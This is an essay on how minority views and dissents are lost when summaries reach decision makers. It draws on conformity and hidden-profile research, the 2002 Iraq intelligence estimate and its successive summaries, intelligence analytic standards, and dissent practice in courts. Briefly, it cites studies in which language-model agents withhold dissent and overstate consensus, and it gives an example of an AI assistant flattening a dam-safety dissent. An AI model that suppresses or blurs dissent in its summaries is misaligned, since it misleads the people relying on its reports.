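# Preserving minority views when AI systems summarize disagreements for human decision makers

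## How a minority view is lost on the way to a decision

People who make decisions for governments, courts and companies seldom read their advisers' full statements. They read a short summary written by an analyst, a clerk, a committee secretary or, more and more often, an AI system. When the statements conflict, this summarizer also decides how much of the conflict the reader will see. A minority view is a position held by fewer sources than another position on the same question, whether or not it is correct. It becomes a dissent when its holder states it against the majority's conclusion. Intelligence agencies, courts and expert panels have long had rules for keeping dissents in front of decision makers, and the spread of AI summaries raises the question of which of those rules AI systems should follow.

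Suppose a water authority asks ten engineers whether an old dam will hold through the coming flood season. Eight expect it to hold and put the chance of failure at about 1%. The other two put it at about 40% because they inspected the east side and saw water seeping through the foundation, which their colleagues have not seen. An assistant condenses the ten reports into one line for the director: "Most experts agree that the dam is safe." This is true, but the director cannot tell from it whether the engineers split six to four or nine to one, or whether the rest expected a failure or declined to answer. The summary also omits the two engineers' estimate and their reason for it, which another engineer could check by inspecting the dam.

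The view of the two engineers can be lost in three ways. They may never state it, because they hear eight colleagues call the dam safe and go along. The assistant may leave it out of the summary. Or the assistant may include it in words that hide its strength or its reasons, such as "some participants raised maintenance concerns". The director is about equally uninformed in all three cases, but only the last two can be detected by comparing the summary with the ten reports. Detecting the first requires knowing what the engineers think in private.

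### Views that nobody states

Consensus pressure is anything that moves members of a group to state the majority's answer without new evidence. The best-known measurements of it come from the psychologist Solomon Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956). Asch had groups of seven to nine students say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one student in each group were working for him, and on 12 of the 18 comparisons they unanimously named a wrong line, off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The remaining student didn't know this and answered next to last. Across 123 such students, 36.8% of the answers on those 12 comparisons were wrong, compared with 0.7% among 37 students who wrote down their judgments without hearing anyone else's.

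Among the students, 24% never gave a wrong answer and 27% gave eight or more. Nearly two thirds of all answers under pressure were correct, which Asch took as evidence that the lines influenced the students' answers more than the majority did.

Some of the errors were withholding (stating the majority's answer in public but a different one in private), but some students had really changed their minds. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) describes interviews in which one group had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right" and others had yielded so as not to spoil the experimenter's results. A variation in the 1956 monograph gives a rough idea of how much depended on speaking in public. Fourteen students heard the majority answer aloud but wrote their own answers on paper, and their error rate was 12.5%, about a third of the original rate. The sample was small, and the writing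 was not fully private because all but one of the students assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheets with the majority's answers.

Asch also varied the size of the majority. A single opponent had little effect (3.6% errors), two produced 13.6% and three produced 31.8%, but larger majorities, even of fifteen, added little more. Having an ally mattered more than the size of the majority. When one other person gave the correct answers, the student made only a quarter as many errors. If that partner joined the majority after six comparisons, errors rose to about the level of students who had faced a unanimous group throughout. If the partner left the room instead, errors rose less. Even a dissenter whose answers were further from the truth than the majority's brought errors down to 9%. Stating a dissent can therefore help a group even when the dissent is mistaken, because it makes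 it easier for others to say what they see. If a panel receives a draft summary that omits the only dissent, its members are in something like the position of the student without a partner.

The effect has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the line task with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when each correct answer earned a Swiss franc. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%. Their subjects also answered five political questions after hearing a unanimous group. When the group wanted more power for trade unions, 72% of subjects said yes, compared with 29% when the group said no. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. This gap is the difference between the effects of two opposite pressures. Because every subject heard a group before answering the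 political questions, the study did not measure how far either group pulled people from their own opinions. Still, the results suggest that a record of what people said in a meeting can be a poor guide to what they want.

A perfectly faithful summarizer would reproduce such a record, gaps included. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model agents also withhold dissent when they discuss a question. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026), groups of agents ended in full agreement far more often than human groups did.

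### Facts that only one member knows

A group can miss what one of its members knows even when nobody feels any pressure. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) devised a type of task now called a hidden profile, in which members can identify the best option only by combining facts they hold separately. Groups of four students had to choose among three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones, while Candidates B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. When every member read all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose A.

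The researchers divided the same facts unevenly among the members of another 38 groups. Each member saw only two of A's eight good points but all four of the bad ones, while the descriptions of A's rivals left out most of their faults. Together, the four members of each group still had the complete profiles, and the researchers had told them that other members might have information they lacked. Only 18% of these groups chose A.

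In the version where each member's facts favored B, support for B rose from 61% of the students before discussion to 75% after it, so discussion did not correct the error. Stasser and Titus explain this partly by noting that a fact has more chances to come up when more members know it. If each member who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it (an invented figure), a fact that all four know has about a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. Members also tend to remember and offer facts that favor the candidate they already prefer.

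An early lead was very hard to overturn. Of the 25 groups that began with three members against one, none adopted the lone member's candidate. All seven groups that chose A despite the scattered facts had, by chance, at least two members who favored A from the start. Seven groups is a small sample, but the pattern fits what Asch saw when a student had a partner.

A group's beliefs about its task affect whether it reaches the right answer. In *Discovery of hidden profiles by decision making groups*, students read a murder mystery and met to discuss it, with the critical clues divided among them. Of the groups that believed they had enough evidence to determine the culprit, 67% identified the right person, compared with 35% of the groups that believed the evidence was insufficient and they could only make a judgment. The groups that believed they had enough evidence also spent more of their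 discussion on the critical clues.

The seepage at the dam is a fact of this kind, since two of the ten engineers know about it. A summarizer who judges a point's importance by how many reports mention it will rank the seepage near the bottom, below things that all ten engineers and probably the director already knew.

### Losses in sampling and in successive summaries

A plainly stated view may still never reach the summarizer. Suppose 5% of the sources in a large consultation state a view, and the summarizer reads 20 statements drawn at random. The probability that none of the 20 contains the view is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In another 38% of samples the view appears exactly once, and a reader may well take it for an eccentricity. The summarizer would have to read 59 statements to have a 95% chance of seeing the view. If half of the people who hold the view keep it to themselves, only 2.5%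 of the statements contain it, and the chance that a sample of 20 misses it rises to 60%.

A minority view can also be lost when summaries are themselves summarized. A working group summarizes its members' views, a department summarizes its working groups, and an assistant summarizes the department for the person who decides. If the view has a 70% chance of being kept at each layer, its chance of getting through all three is 0.7³, or about 34%. If it also had to get into the sample of 20, its chance of reaching the decision maker is about 22%.

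These figures rest on the assumption that the layers are independent, but real layers are not. Summarizers who share a rule of thumb, such as mentioning only what at least a tenth of the sources support, will all drop the same views, while a dissent in the opening paragraph of one summary has a good chance of getting into the next. Either way, someone who works only from the previous summary cannot restore what an earlier summarizer left out.

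A view can also get through every layer but lose the details a decision maker needs. "Two of ten engineers put the chance of failure at 40% because they saw seepage under the east side" becomes "two engineers were concerned about the foundation", and then "some concerns remain". Each shortening is defensible, but the final version omits the number of engineers, their estimate and their evidence, so the director can neither weigh the concern nor send anyone to check it.

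Even a dissent reported in full gives readers a chance to reconsider without ensuring that they will. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people individual information about a personnel decision, then had them read the protocol of a group discussion in which all the facts came out. These readers had all the information they needed, but they still hardly ever solved the hidden profile.

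### Why an improbable view can change a decision

Even if the majority is usually right, how much the director loses by hearing only from the majority depends on the stakes. Suppose that lowering the reservoir costs 1 million and removes the risk of a failure that would cost 20 million. If the chance of failure is p, leaving the water where it is has an expected cost of 20p million, so lowering it is worth the cost once p reaches 5%. In general, the threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the cost of the harm.

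The eight engineers' estimate of 1% is below the 5% threshold, and the two engineers' estimate of 40% is far above it. A director who gave all ten equal weight would arrive at 8.8% and lower the water. If w is the weight that the director puts on the two engineers' estimate, the combined chance of failure is 1% + w × 39%, which reaches 5% when w is a little over 10%. The director could therefore think the majority almost nine times as likely to be right and would still do better to lower the water. A director who was told only that "most experts agree that the dam is safe" would have no reason to lower it.

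The share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is true, so two dissenting engineers out of ten do not imply a 20% chance of failure. The same calculation often goes against the minority. If lowering the reservoir cost 10 million, the threshold would be 50%, and even a director who fully believed the two engineers would not lower it. A summarizer who does not know what the precaution costs is therefore poorly placed to judge whether a dissent matters, and has some reason to report the dissent's strength and grounds and leave the calculation to the reader.

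### Disagreements about facts and about values

Whether the dam will hold is a question of fact, so the quality of the evidence should count. One engineer who has seen the seepage may deserve more attention than five who have not. But if some residents would accept a higher risk of flooding to keep the reservoir full for their farms, the disagreement is about values, and an inspection can't settle it. The number of people who hold a view then matters in a way it does not for the seepage, and so do who they are and what they stand to lose. A summary that omits the farmers misrepresents the public, even if the final decision would have gone against them.

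Stasser and Titus use a related distinction between intellective tasks, which have one correct answer under an accepted system of logic, and judgmental tasks, which do not. The two distinctions divide questions differently. A forecast about the dam concerns a fact, but nobody can demonstrate the answer on the day of the decision, so a panel will treat it much like a judgment.

Most practical questions involve both facts and values. Whether the authority should lower the reservoir depends on the factual question of how likely the dam is to fail, and on a value judgment about how to weigh a lost harvest against a flooded village. Two people may both oppose lowering the water, one because she trusts the foundation and the other because he puts the harvest first. A summarizer who counts them as two votes for the same view hides that new evidence about the seepage could change only her mind.

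The opposite error is false balance, which makes a weakly supported view look about as well supported as a strong one. A director who reads "experts are divided" about a panel that split 97 to 3 is also misinformed. Experiments have shown that false balance can change what readers believe about expert opinion.

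## The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq: a dissent followed through successive summaries

When American intelligence agencies write a joint report, an agency that disagrees can include a dissent in its own words. The best-documented test of this practice is the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs. Investigators later published or quoted most of its versions, so readers can follow a single dissent as officials cut the estimate from about 90 pages to a few, then to one, and rewrote its conclusions for the public.

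A National Intelligence Estimate is the agencies' most authoritative joint judgment on a national security question. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), an officer of the National Intelligence Council, which manages the estimates, outlines the questions and arranges a draft. Experts at each agency comment on it, and agency representatives then meet to settle the wording. If a representative objects to a passage and can't persuade the others, the agency may write a dissenting footnote, or a longer text box if it objects to much of a section. The agency heads then approve the estimate, usually on the day they receive it. The process normally takes three to six months, but the Iraq estimate took about three weeks because senators wanted it before they voted on the use of force.

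Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for estimates from 1952 to 1967, wrote that each estimate belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence. The agency heads could try to persuade him but could not outvote him, and those who still disagreed could state their views in footnotes. The law gives dissenters less than this custom does, because the National Security Act requires estimates to include alternate views only "whenever the Council considers appropriate", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the majority's text, therefore also decides whether dissents appear.

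### Two dissents about one program

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminum. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope used in bombs. It came to see the tubes as the main evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. Analysts at the Department of Energy, the government's main center of nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were more likely for rockets. Iraq had already declared tubes of the same alloy, diameter and length for its 81-millimeter rockets, and the walls of the tubes it was trying to buy were more than three times as thick as those of known aluminum centrifuge rotors.

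The Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, because of other purchases and the activities of Iraqi nuclear scientists. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) accepted Energy's analysis of the tubes but found the remaining evidence unpersuasive too. A line such as "some agencies disagreed" would have merged two separate dissents, one about the tubes and one about the whole program.

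INR's position was also easy to overstate as a claim that Iraq had no nuclear weapons program. In its alternative view, printed in the declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), INR granted that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons and that Iraq might be pursuing a full program. But it considered the evidence "inadequate to support such a judgment" and declined to predict when Iraq could have a bomb.

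INR turned out to be right about both questions, and Energy only about the tubes. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear capability after 1991 and that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets. These findings appear in the *Case Study* that the president's WMD Commission published in March 2005.

### What each version kept

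The table follows the objection about the tubes through five documents from the last three months of 2002.

| Document | What remained of the objection | Dissenters named? | Reasons given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full estimate (classified, about 90 pages) | Energy's and INR's own accounts in an annex | Yes | Yes, at length |
| Key Judgments (classified) | Energy: the tubes "probably are not part of the program"; INR: "far more likely" for another purpose | Yes | INR's only, briefly |
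| President's Summary (classified, one page) | INR and Energy: the tubes "more likely are intended for conventional weapon uses" | Yes | None in the published extracts |
| White paper (public) | "some believe that these tubes are probably intended for conventional weapons programs" | No | No |
| CIA review of Iraq's arms declaration (December) | Nothing | No | No |

The Key Judgments, the estimate's opening summary, presented the dissents fairly well. The first paragraph directed readers to INR's alternative view, which took up two paragraphs at the end. INR gave reasons that others could check, including the very large number of tubes, how the Iraqis had tested them and how little they had done to keep the purchases secret. Energy's objection was a single sentence in parentheses, but it came directly after the claim it disputed.

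The President's Summary included the dissenters' names and conclusions, as well as INR's broader judgment that the evidence indicated "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort". For a time, even senators were unsure whether it included the dissents, because the White House had refused to release the page. *Bush and CIA Won't Release Paper* (Jehl, 2004) reported that, according to congressional officials, the page contained none of them. The WMD Commission had access to the page, and the sentences it quotes show that those officials were mistaken.

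The dissent lost the most detail in the white paper, which the CIA published on October 4, 2002, a week before Congress voted. The white paper stated that "all intelligence experts agree" that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons and could use the tubes in centrifuges. It then noted that "some believe" the tubes were for conventional weapons, but omitted the fact that the government's own nuclear experts were among them. Officials of the National Intelligence Council told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that they did not mention disagreements between agencies in public documents because Iraq might learn that rockets would make a believable cover story. This is a weak explanation for leaving out the agencies' names, since Iraq could already learn from the white paper that some American specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons.

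The editors made some changes for reasons other than secrecy. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) reports that they deleted "we judge" or "we assess" from five findings and removed the box that rated the agencies' confidence in their conclusions. The official in charge told the Senate committee that the paper might appear without a named author, and readers would then not know who "we" were. He thought the heading "key judgments" showed clearly enough that these were assessments. His concern about style was reasonable, but deleting the words turned "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" into a statement of fact.

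The white paper also dropped an Air Force footnote about Iraq's drones. Air Force intelligence was mainly responsible for analyzing such aircraft and believed Iraq's were primarily for reconnaissance. In the public version, "most analysts" thought that one of them was probably for delivering biological weapons.

### Who counted as most agencies

According to the classified estimate, "most agencies" believed that the tubes were for centrifuges. This was correct as a count, since four agencies held this view and two disagreed. But two of the four, the National Security Agency and the agency that handled satellite imagery, collect intelligence and do not analyze evidence from all sources. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the agencies doing such analysis were evenly split, with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency against Energy and INR.

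The white paper attributed the majority view to "most intelligence specialists" rather than to most agencies, though nobody seems to have counted the specialists. Energy Department officials told the committee that the vast majority of scientists and nuclear experts at the department and its laboratories disagreed with the CIA, so a count of those who knew most about centrifuges could well have found a majority against the CIA's view. Readers learn little from words like "most" and "some" unless the summarizer also states who was counted and what they were qualified to judge.

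### A dissent in the wrong place

INR's third objection was to a passage about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa. INR called those claims "highly dubious" in a text box meant for the nuclear section. Late in the editing, the council's staff moved the discussion of the tubes to an annex and split INR's box in two. The sentence about uranium also went to the annex, about 60 pages from the passage it disputed. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, this was an accident. INR's analysts received the new draft and edited their text further, but did not notice the move.

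The estimate included INR's objection in full, but not in the uranium passage, so someone who read only that passage would have missed it. One INR analyst told the committee that many readers read only the Key Judgments, which mentioned neither the uranium claim nor the objection.

In December the CIA omitted the dissents entirely from its review of Iraq's declaration to the United Nations, which it titled "U.S. Analysis". The review criticized Iraq for failing to explain the tubes or its efforts to procure uranium from Niger. Analysts from INR and Energy had helped to examine the declaration but left before the CIA drafted its points. An INR analyst complained by email that the CIA knew both agencies' positions and should have included them. The complaint reached the CIA on December 23, but the talking points the CIA produced a week later still omitted them.

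### Readers who saw the dissent

The President's Summary offers a rare look at what happens when a dissent reaches the president. Waas (2006), in *What Bush Was Told About Iraq*, cites senior officials who said that CIA director George Tenet handed the page to President Bush, who read it in front of him. Less than a week later, in a speech in Cincinnati, Bush cited Iraq's attempts to buy tubes "needed for gas centrifuges" and did not mention any disagreement. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, said in 2003 that nobody had told the president or her of doubts about the underlying intelligence. A January 2003 memo naming the agencies on each side had gone to her and dozens of other officials.

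Waas relies on unnamed officials for his account of what Bush read, but not for the wording of the summary. Its readers learned that two agencies disagreed, but apparently not why. The WMD Commission found that the CIA kept telling senior policymakers about the disagreement while suggesting that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi "cover story".

It may also have mattered that INR's view was the reassuring one. In the dam example, the minority gave the more alarming estimate, so a director who put even a little weight on it had reason to act. Suppose instead that the majority puts the chance of a hostile nuclear program at 90% and the minority at 10%, and that an official would act at 20% (all invented figures). An official who gives the two sides equal weight arrives at 50% and still acts. A reassuring dissent changes such a decision only if the reader accepts it almost completely,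 which is hard to do without seeing the reasons.

### Errors that nobody disputed

INR's alternative view covered only the nuclear program. The estimate also stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", and no agency wrote a footnote to that sentence. The Iraq Survey Group later found no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones. Even a perfect summary of the agencies' views would have misled readers about these weapons, because the agencies shared the mistake. The agents in a group of AI systems can also all make the same mistake.

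Much of the agencies' agreement came from relying on the same evidence. Nearly all their information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The council had also skipped its usual review by outside experts because the deadline was short. Its vice chairman told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that such experts would have been an "amen chorus" because none had different views, which may have been true, but the council did not check.

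The absence of a footnote did not always mean agreement. One INR analyst told the committee that he had disagreed with the majority about the drones, and that his failure to join the Air Force's footnote was "probably an example of the speed of the process". Some people at the CIA would have preferred the estimate to say "we judge that" Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The committee still doubted that more time would have corrected the estimate's fundamental errors, and most of the analysts it interviewed said that their main conclusions would have been the same.

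### The rules since 2004

The Iraq estimate and the attacks of September 11 led Congress to pass the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee the agencies, and it requires regular reviews of their analysis. According to the National Intelligence University, reviewers must check, among other things, whether reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments".

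The detailed rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which replaced a 2007 version and has since had several technical amendments. Two of its nine standards of analytic tradecraft bear directly on minority views. Under the seventh, significant differences in judgment, such as those between agencies, "should be fully considered and brought to the attention of customers". Under the fourth, analysts should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, particularly when there is much uncertainty or when an unlikely event would have serious results.

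The fourth standard could help even when no agency dissents. In 2002 no agency argued that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons, so there was no difference to report under the seventh standard. An analyst following the fourth would still have had to consider that possibility and name the indicators that would make it more or less likely. The directive also gives verbal probabilities fixed meanings, such as 55 to 80% for "likely" and 5 to 20% for "very unlikely". If dissenters and the majority both use these terms, a reader can tell how far apart they are.

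The seventh standard requires less than the agencies already did in 2002. A report can meet it without naming the dissenting agency, giving its reasons, using its words or placing its view next to the disputed claim. The classified estimate would probably have met this standard. A short product must also meet the standards, but "in a manner appropriate to its purpose", so the writer of a one-page version must still decide how much of a dissent to keep.

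Also, only agencies can add footnotes, so an analyst who disagrees with her own agency does not get one. The 2004 act gave such analysts another option. ODNI's *Objectivity* describes an ombuds who counsels analysts, arbitrates and can open inquiries into bias or political pressure. Under Directive 203, analysts outside ODNI normally have to try their own agency's procedures first, unless they fear that those procedures will not keep the matter confidential.

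### One agreed text in Britain

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, by contrast, brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from the main policy departments to issue a single agreed assessment. Dissenting members can't add footnotes, so doubts have to go into the common text. This worked rather well for the aluminum tubes. The WMD Commission reports that the British committee thought the tubes could be used in centrifuges after some modification, but noted that it had no definitive intelligence that they were for a nuclear program. Readers saw the claim and the doubt together, but didn't learn who held the doubt or how strongly.

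The dossier on Iraq that the British government published in September 2002 showed the weakness of the system. Brian Jones, who led a group of weapons analysts in the Defence Intelligence Staff, objected in writing that the dossier's claims about chemical weapons were too firm. His superiors overruled him based on a new intelligence report that his group was not allowed to see. The Secret Intelligence Service later withdrew that report.

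Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) concluded that managers should have arranged for the experts to see the report instead of judging its significance themselves. It also found a serious weakness in the dossier, which did not make the committee's warnings about the limits of the intelligence clear enough. To protect dissenters, Butler supported letting defense analysts take their objections in confidence to an existing staff counsellor. Objectors would get a hearing inside the system, but ministers would not learn through this arrangement that anyone had objected.

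A British minister receives a text that all the members had to accept, which makes it easy to use but may hide a compromise. An American official can see who disagreed, but has to work out whom to believe. The American format seems better suited to a case like the tubes, where the dissenters had relevant expertise and reasons that someone could check. It helps less when the evidence is thin, because the official then mainly needs to know that everyone is unsure.

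### Recent American practice

Intelligence summaries on the origin of COVID-19 reported the agencies' disagreement more fully. In ODNI's August 2021 summary, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favored natural exposure to an infected animal, with low confidence. One agency favored a laboratory incident, with moderate confidence, and three could not choose. ODNI's June 2023 report identified the FBI and the Energy Department as favoring a laboratory origin, for different reasons, and the CIA as one of two agencies that remained undecided. In January 2025 the CIA began to favor a research-related origin, with low confidence.

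The National Intelligence Council used a similar format in an April 2025 memo on the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. The agencies judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States. FBI analysts broadly agreed but added a partial dissent, assessing that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members migrate and using them as proxies. Here the majority's view was the politically awkward one, because President Trump had justified deportations by asserting that the gang acted at the Venezuelan government's direction. The memo became public in May 2025, shortly before the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the council's acting chairman and his deputy. Her office said the dismissals were meant to counter politicized intelligence, while critics saw them as retaliation. Rules that keep a minority's view in the text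 don't protect the authors if officials dislike the main conclusion.

### Assigning someone to disagree

An organization can assign someone to dissent when nobody does. Israel's military intelligence set up a small review department for this purpose after the surprise attack of October 1973, which its analysts had failed to predict because they were confident that Egypt was not ready for war. The department is often called *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, described its work in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Experienced officers write papers against the prevailing assessment and send them directly to the director of military intelligence and the main decision makers. They can also explore sudden changes for the worse that nobody else considers likely.

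The department did not prevent the surprise of October 7, 2023. According to Israeli press reports, its head wrote papers in the preceding weeks that questioned the belief that Hamas was deterred. The reports do not establish that he foresaw an invasion as large as the one that came. A warning from someone who had no assignment to disagree is better documented. Bergman and Goldman reported in the *New York Times* in November 2023 that an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit had warned in July that a Hamas exercise closely matched a captured invasion plan. A colonel praised her analysis but dismissed the scenario as "totally imaginative".

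Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest why an assigned critic may have limited influence. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared groups facing a sincere dissenter with groups facing a person told to argue for the minority view. They varied what the group knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion, and in one version the group knew that the advocate believed the assigned position. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any version of the role. In a related experiment the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to prompt people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. People who know a critic is playing a part may feel they have dealt with the objection once they have answered it.

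The researchers studied laboratory groups and measured the ideas people produced, not whether an intelligence service would have avoided a surprise. They also compared two kinds of dissent, so the result does not show that a devil's advocate is worse than no dissenter. But Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) obtained a compatible result with 201 employees and managers. Real disagreement among members made groups less prone to look only for information that supported their preferred option, and it did so more effectively than a devil's advocate.

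An assigned critic therefore seems most useful for raising views that nobody holds, such as that Iraq had no chemical weapons. When someone already disagrees, it is probably better to find that person and print the objection. In 2002 this would have included asking the INR analyst who doubted the majority's view of the drones to sign a footnote.

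## Courts: dissents written by the dissenters

In the Iraq estimate, the staff who managed the majority's text also decided where the State Department's dissent appeared. A US Supreme Court justice who disagrees with a ruling has more control. She writes her own dissent, her colleagues cannot edit it, and the Court publishes it in the same document as the ruling.

### From the vote to publication

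The nine justices discuss each case with nobody else in the room. According to U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures*, the chief justice speaks first and the others follow in order of seniority, without interruptions. They then vote in the same order. The newest justice therefore votes after hearing all eight colleagues, much like Asch's student, who answered next to last. But the vote is provisional, and the justices may exchange drafts for months before committing themselves.

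If the chief justice is in the majority, he chooses one of its members to write the opinion of the Court. Otherwise the most senior justice in the majority chooses. The most senior dissenter can assign the dissent in the same way, though any justice may still write separately. EBSCO's *Writing of Supreme Court opinions* traces the practice of assigning dissents to Justice William Brennan in the late 1980s. The justice writing for the majority sends a draft to all the participating justices. They reply with memos joining it, asking for changes, refusing to join or saying they will wait to read the other opinions.

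Some justices change sides between the first vote and publication. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) cites a study of the 1969 to 1985 terms in which at least one justice switched in 36.6% of cases, usually toward the majority. Justice Byron White joined the majority in 22.5% of the cases in which he had first voted with the minority, and moved the other way in only 3.3%. Pressure to reach consensus could explain this pattern, but so could a persuasive majority draft.

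Draft dissents can also help the dissenters. Ginsburg (2007), in *The Role of Dissenting Opinions*, recalls writing a dissent for herself and one other justice that won over enough colleagues to become the opinion of the Court. More often, a good dissent improves the majority's text. Ginsburg wrote the 1996 ruling that the Virginia Military Institute could not exclude women, and she thought the published version was "ever so much better than my first draft" because Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent had forced her to refine it.

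The majority also has to decide whether to answer the dissent in print. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), which requires a unanimous jury to convict someone of a serious crime, Justice Neil Gorsuch replied repeatedly to Justice Samuel Alito's dissent. In one footnote he granted that "the dissent is right about one thing". Readers can check such replies against the dissent and see when the majority leaves an objection unanswered. Epstein and colleagues estimated the work involved in replying from 335 signed opinions in argued cases. A single dissent was associated with about 1,000 more words in the majority opinion if the majority mentioned it, and had no clear effect on length otherwise.

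The vote stays secret until the Court announces its decision, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *How The Court Works*. The Court then releases all the opinions together and lists who joined each one, sometimes specifying which parts they joined. By contrast, the assistant that condensed the ten engineers' reports on the dam wrote both sides' views in its own words, and neither group of engineers had to answer the other.

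### From separate opinions to one opinion and back

In the English tradition, each appeal judge gave an opinion, and readers compared the opinions to work out the result. The US Supreme Court began the same way. John Marshall, chief justice from 1801 to 1835, introduced a single opinion for the Court, which he usually wrote himself. His colleagues could still write separate opinions, but dissents remained fairly uncommon until about 1940. Between 1952 and 2008, at least one justice dissented in about 62% of cases.

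Lower courts have one opinion to follow, whereas nine separate opinions might leave them unsure which rule to apply. Readers can still find the objections to that opinion in the dissents.

### Three European courts

The Court of Justice of the European Union issues one judgment in the name of the whole court. Its statute requires the judges to keep their deliberations secret, so readers learn neither the vote nor whether anyone disagreed. In many cases an advocate general, a member of the court who does not vote, publishes a reasoned opinion before the judges rule. That opinion may reach a different answer from the judgment, but readers can't learn from it what any of the judges thought.

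By contrast, Article 45 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles any judge of the European Court of Human Rights to deliver a separate opinion if a judgment is not fully unanimous, and the court attaches that opinion to the judgment. A judge who does not want to write one may just record that she dissents, which makes the count of dissenters accurate but gives readers no reasoning to evaluate.

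Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has allowed separate opinions since the law changed in 1970. A judge who writes one must have raised the view during deliberations, so colleagues have had a chance to answer it or change their minds. The court may also publish the vote. *Judicial Dissent* (2010) notes that the continental legislatures that granted this right gave it to constitutional courts but not to ordinary ones. The usual reason was that constitutional judges review the acts of governments and parliaments, which gives them a political function.

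### The case against publishing dissents

Ginsburg accepted, up to a point, the argument that a unanimous court may command more respect and give clearer guidance. All nine justices signed the 1954 ruling against school segregation, *Brown v. Board of Education*, and she thought their unanimity gave it extra weight. She also followed Justice Louis Brandeis in believing that in most matters settling a rule is more important than settling it correctly. Brandeis wrote many dissents that he never published, sometimes because the majority had softened its opinion and sometimes because he expected the ruling to do little harm. Bumatay (2024), a federal appeals judge who had written more than 50 dissents, asks in *The Value of Dissent* whether writing separately so often adds to the country's divisions.

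But unanimity impresses readers only if the judges were free to dissent. The European Union's court would publish a ruling like *Brown* in the same form whether its judges had split 9 to 0 or 5 to 4, so it cannot gain authority from visible agreement. Scalia made a different reply, which Ginsburg quotes with approval. He thought dissents "augment rather than diminish the prestige of the Court" when a decision turns out to be a terrible mistake. Justice Benjamin Curtis, for example, dissented in 1857 when the Court held in *Dred Scott* that the descendants of enslaved Africans could never be American citizens.

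The other main objection is that signed dissents can threaten judges' independence. Judges of the European Union's court serve six-year terms that governments can renew, and issuing a single judgment without dissents prevents a government from punishing a judge for her vote. Ginsburg adds that judges in many continental systems depend on higher-ranking colleagues for promotion, which gives them a similar reason not to sign a dissent.

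Secrecy can protect dissenting judges, but so can terms that don't depend on reappointment. The reform that allowed German constitutional judges to publish dissents also gave them a single 12-year term. Judges on the European Court of Human Rights now serve nine years and cannot be reappointed, and US federal judges serve for life. The objection to signed dissents therefore seems strongest where judges need someone's approval to keep their jobs. Employees who disagree with their managers are often in that position.

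### Disagreements that judges keep to themselves

Even judges with life tenure do not publish every disagreement. Epstein and colleagues call this dissent aversion. They argue that writing a dissent takes time and annoys colleagues who then have to revise the majority opinion, so a judge will dissent only if she expects enough influence or satisfaction to outweigh these drawbacks.

In the federal courts of appeals, where three judges usually hear a case, about 8% of a sample of 1,025 published opinions from 1989 to 1991 had dissents. The Supreme Court's rate was more than seven times as high. Part of this gap exists because nine people have more opportunities to disagree than three. Suppose each judge independently favors the appellant with probability p, and a disagreement leads to a dissent with probability d. The chance of a dissent on a panel of n judges is then d × (1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ).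 With p = 0.7 and d = 0.25, this is 15.8% for three judges and 24.0% for nine, an increase of about half. With p = 0.9, the rate slightly more than doubles.

Epstein and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to dissent aversion. They probably overstate its effect, since the Supreme Court mostly chooses difficult cases on which lower courts have disagreed.

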